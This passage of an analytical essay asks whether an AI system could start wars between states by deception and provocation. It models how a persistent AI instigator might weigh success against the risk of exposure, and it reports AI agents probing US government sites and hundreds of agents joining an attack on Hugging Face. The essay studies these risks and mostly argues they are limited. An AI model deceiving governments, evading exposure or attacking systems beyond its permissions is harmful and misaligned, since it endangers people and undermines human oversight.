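Fearon is sceptical that AI will make wars between nuclear powers more attractive. In the Perry World House collection, he argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not let one nuclear power safely disarm another. The attacker could never test its plan in the real world, while the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from networks. A plan to start a war by deception would be just as hard to test. Fearon worries more about small groups using AGI to build weapons of mass destruction or to run campaigns of "mass subversion" that weaken a society from within.

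Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, points out that what leaders believe about AGI may matter more than what it can do. A government might attack because it feared that a rival would soon be able to disarm it, even if the fear was baseless. An instigator would then only need to strengthen an existing fear. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger is greatest during a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, arguing that competitors in a hurry neglect safety.

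AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* says that AI is not going to start a nuclear war soon, which it calls good news. This fairly answers the fear that a machine will launch the missiles, but it leaves open whether an AI could influence the people who make that decision.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems are becoming more persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money. Persuading a minister may be harder than persuading a donor, who can decide alone and risks only a small sum. A minister has advisers who check what he has heard, and the accused government can contradict it.

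Access to secrets could matter more than persuasion, because it would let an AI get around Gartzke's limit. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government sites. Probing a site falls far short of reading a cabinet's private papers, and nothing in the report suggests that the agents were trying to cause a conflict.

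AI agents can also act on a scale that human conspirators would find difficult. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. But an operation with hundreds of participants leaves a lot of evidence. About a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. India has usually taken longer than that to retaliate for a militant attack.

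Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. If either government suspected that an AI had staged a provocation, it could use the channel to ask the other. But the channel is new, and officials would have to use it before they retaliated. It would not directly help other pairs of rivals, such as India and Pakistan.

### Persistence in place of foresight

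An instigator that did not care which war it started, or when, might not need to predict reactions accurately, because it could keep trying. If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of starting a war, and the attempts were independent, 50 attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of starting at least one. The 2 per cent is illustrative, since nobody has measured the true figure.

An instigator that did not care which war it got would have little reason to try. If wars between states continued at their rate since 1816, roughly three every seven years, there would be an almost 90% chance of at least one beginning within five years without its help. An instigator that wanted a war between great powers could not rely on this, because such wars are far rarer.

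Repeated attempts also give governments repeated chances to discover the campaign. Suppose that each failed attempt carries a 10 per cent chance of an exposure that ends it. The chance of ever succeeding is then

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1),

or about 17 per cent, however many attempts the instigator is willing to make. On average, the campaign would end after eight or nine. The table shows how the chance of success varies with both numbers.

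| Chance that an attempt starts a war | 1% risk of exposure per failure | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 17% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 67% | 17% | 6% |
| 10% | 92% | 53% | 27% |

Foresight therefore remains valuable to a persistent instigator. If it could recognize when an attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success, it would succeed about half the time at the middle level of risk, rather than one time in six. Without that skill, persistence works well only if exposure is very unlikely.

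The likelihood of exposure is uncertain. Governments and journalists have often exposed false stories within days, such as the report of an Israeli nuclear threat and the hoax call to Pakistan's president. But finding out who invented a story is harder than showing that it is false, and showing that several false stories have the same author is harder still. Exposure might end only part of a campaign if other copies of the AI system could continue it, though governments would by then be much more suspicious.

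The assumption that attempts are independent matters as much as the risk of exposure. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the chosen governments can be provoked into war, and that if they can, each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. The first attempt then has a 2 per cent chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is only about 20 per cent, even without any risk of exposure. After many failures, the governments probably can't be provoked, and another attempt is very unlikely to work.

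Governments may also learn from each attempt. If the first attempt had a 2 per cent chance of starting a war and each failure cut that chance by a tenth, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts would succeed would be only 18 per cent. But several provocations in quick succession might instead convince a government that its rival was preparing for war, and India's responses to militant attacks have generally grown stronger over time. An instigator would have to know whether its earlier attempts had made the governments more suspicious of each other or of a third party.

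### Raising tension, starting a war and choosing the outcome

Raising tension is the goal that would require the least foresight from an instigator. It would only have to predict that one government would react with alarm, and it could see within days whether that had happened. Crude hoaxes have already produced a ministerial threat and an air-force alert. An AI that forecasts as well as skilled people might time a provocation better than the hoaxers did. But it could still misjudge how the government would react, since alarmed governments sometimes back down or start talking.

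To start any war at all, an outsider needs at least two governments to keep choosing force while they check the evidence and consider settlements. Unlike the provocateur in Baliga and Sjöström's model, the outsider would have to guess how reluctant every leader is to be hawkish. Repeated attempts can make up for some of this ignorance, but they risk exposure, and the governments may learn from them. Good forecasts of where war is likely would help, even if they could not identify which crisis would lead to war.

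Starting a particular war and securing a chosen outcome is much harder than starting any war. An instigator that insisted on one pair of states could not look for more dangerous disputes elsewhere. If this lowered its chance of success per attempt from 2 to 0.2 per cent, and each failure carried a 10 per cent risk of exposure, its chance of succeeding before it was exposed would fall from 17 to 2 per cent. To get the outcome it wanted, it would also have to predict correctly which allies would join, how destructive the war would become and who would win. An AI might also need a war that left intact the power stations and data centres it ran on.

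Researchers can say little in advance about how large a war will become. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) forecasts death tolls for imaginary civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, and for real ones in Turkey, Ethiopia and Myanmar. The plausible range was broad in each case. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025), which draws on about a million recorded events, finds that knowing whether a conflict is civil or interstate does not help to predict its size.

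Governments that plan wars have more control over them than an outside instigator would. They command one of the armies, choose when to attack, and can ask for terms. Yet Lebow found that the states that started wars usually failed to achieve their political aims.
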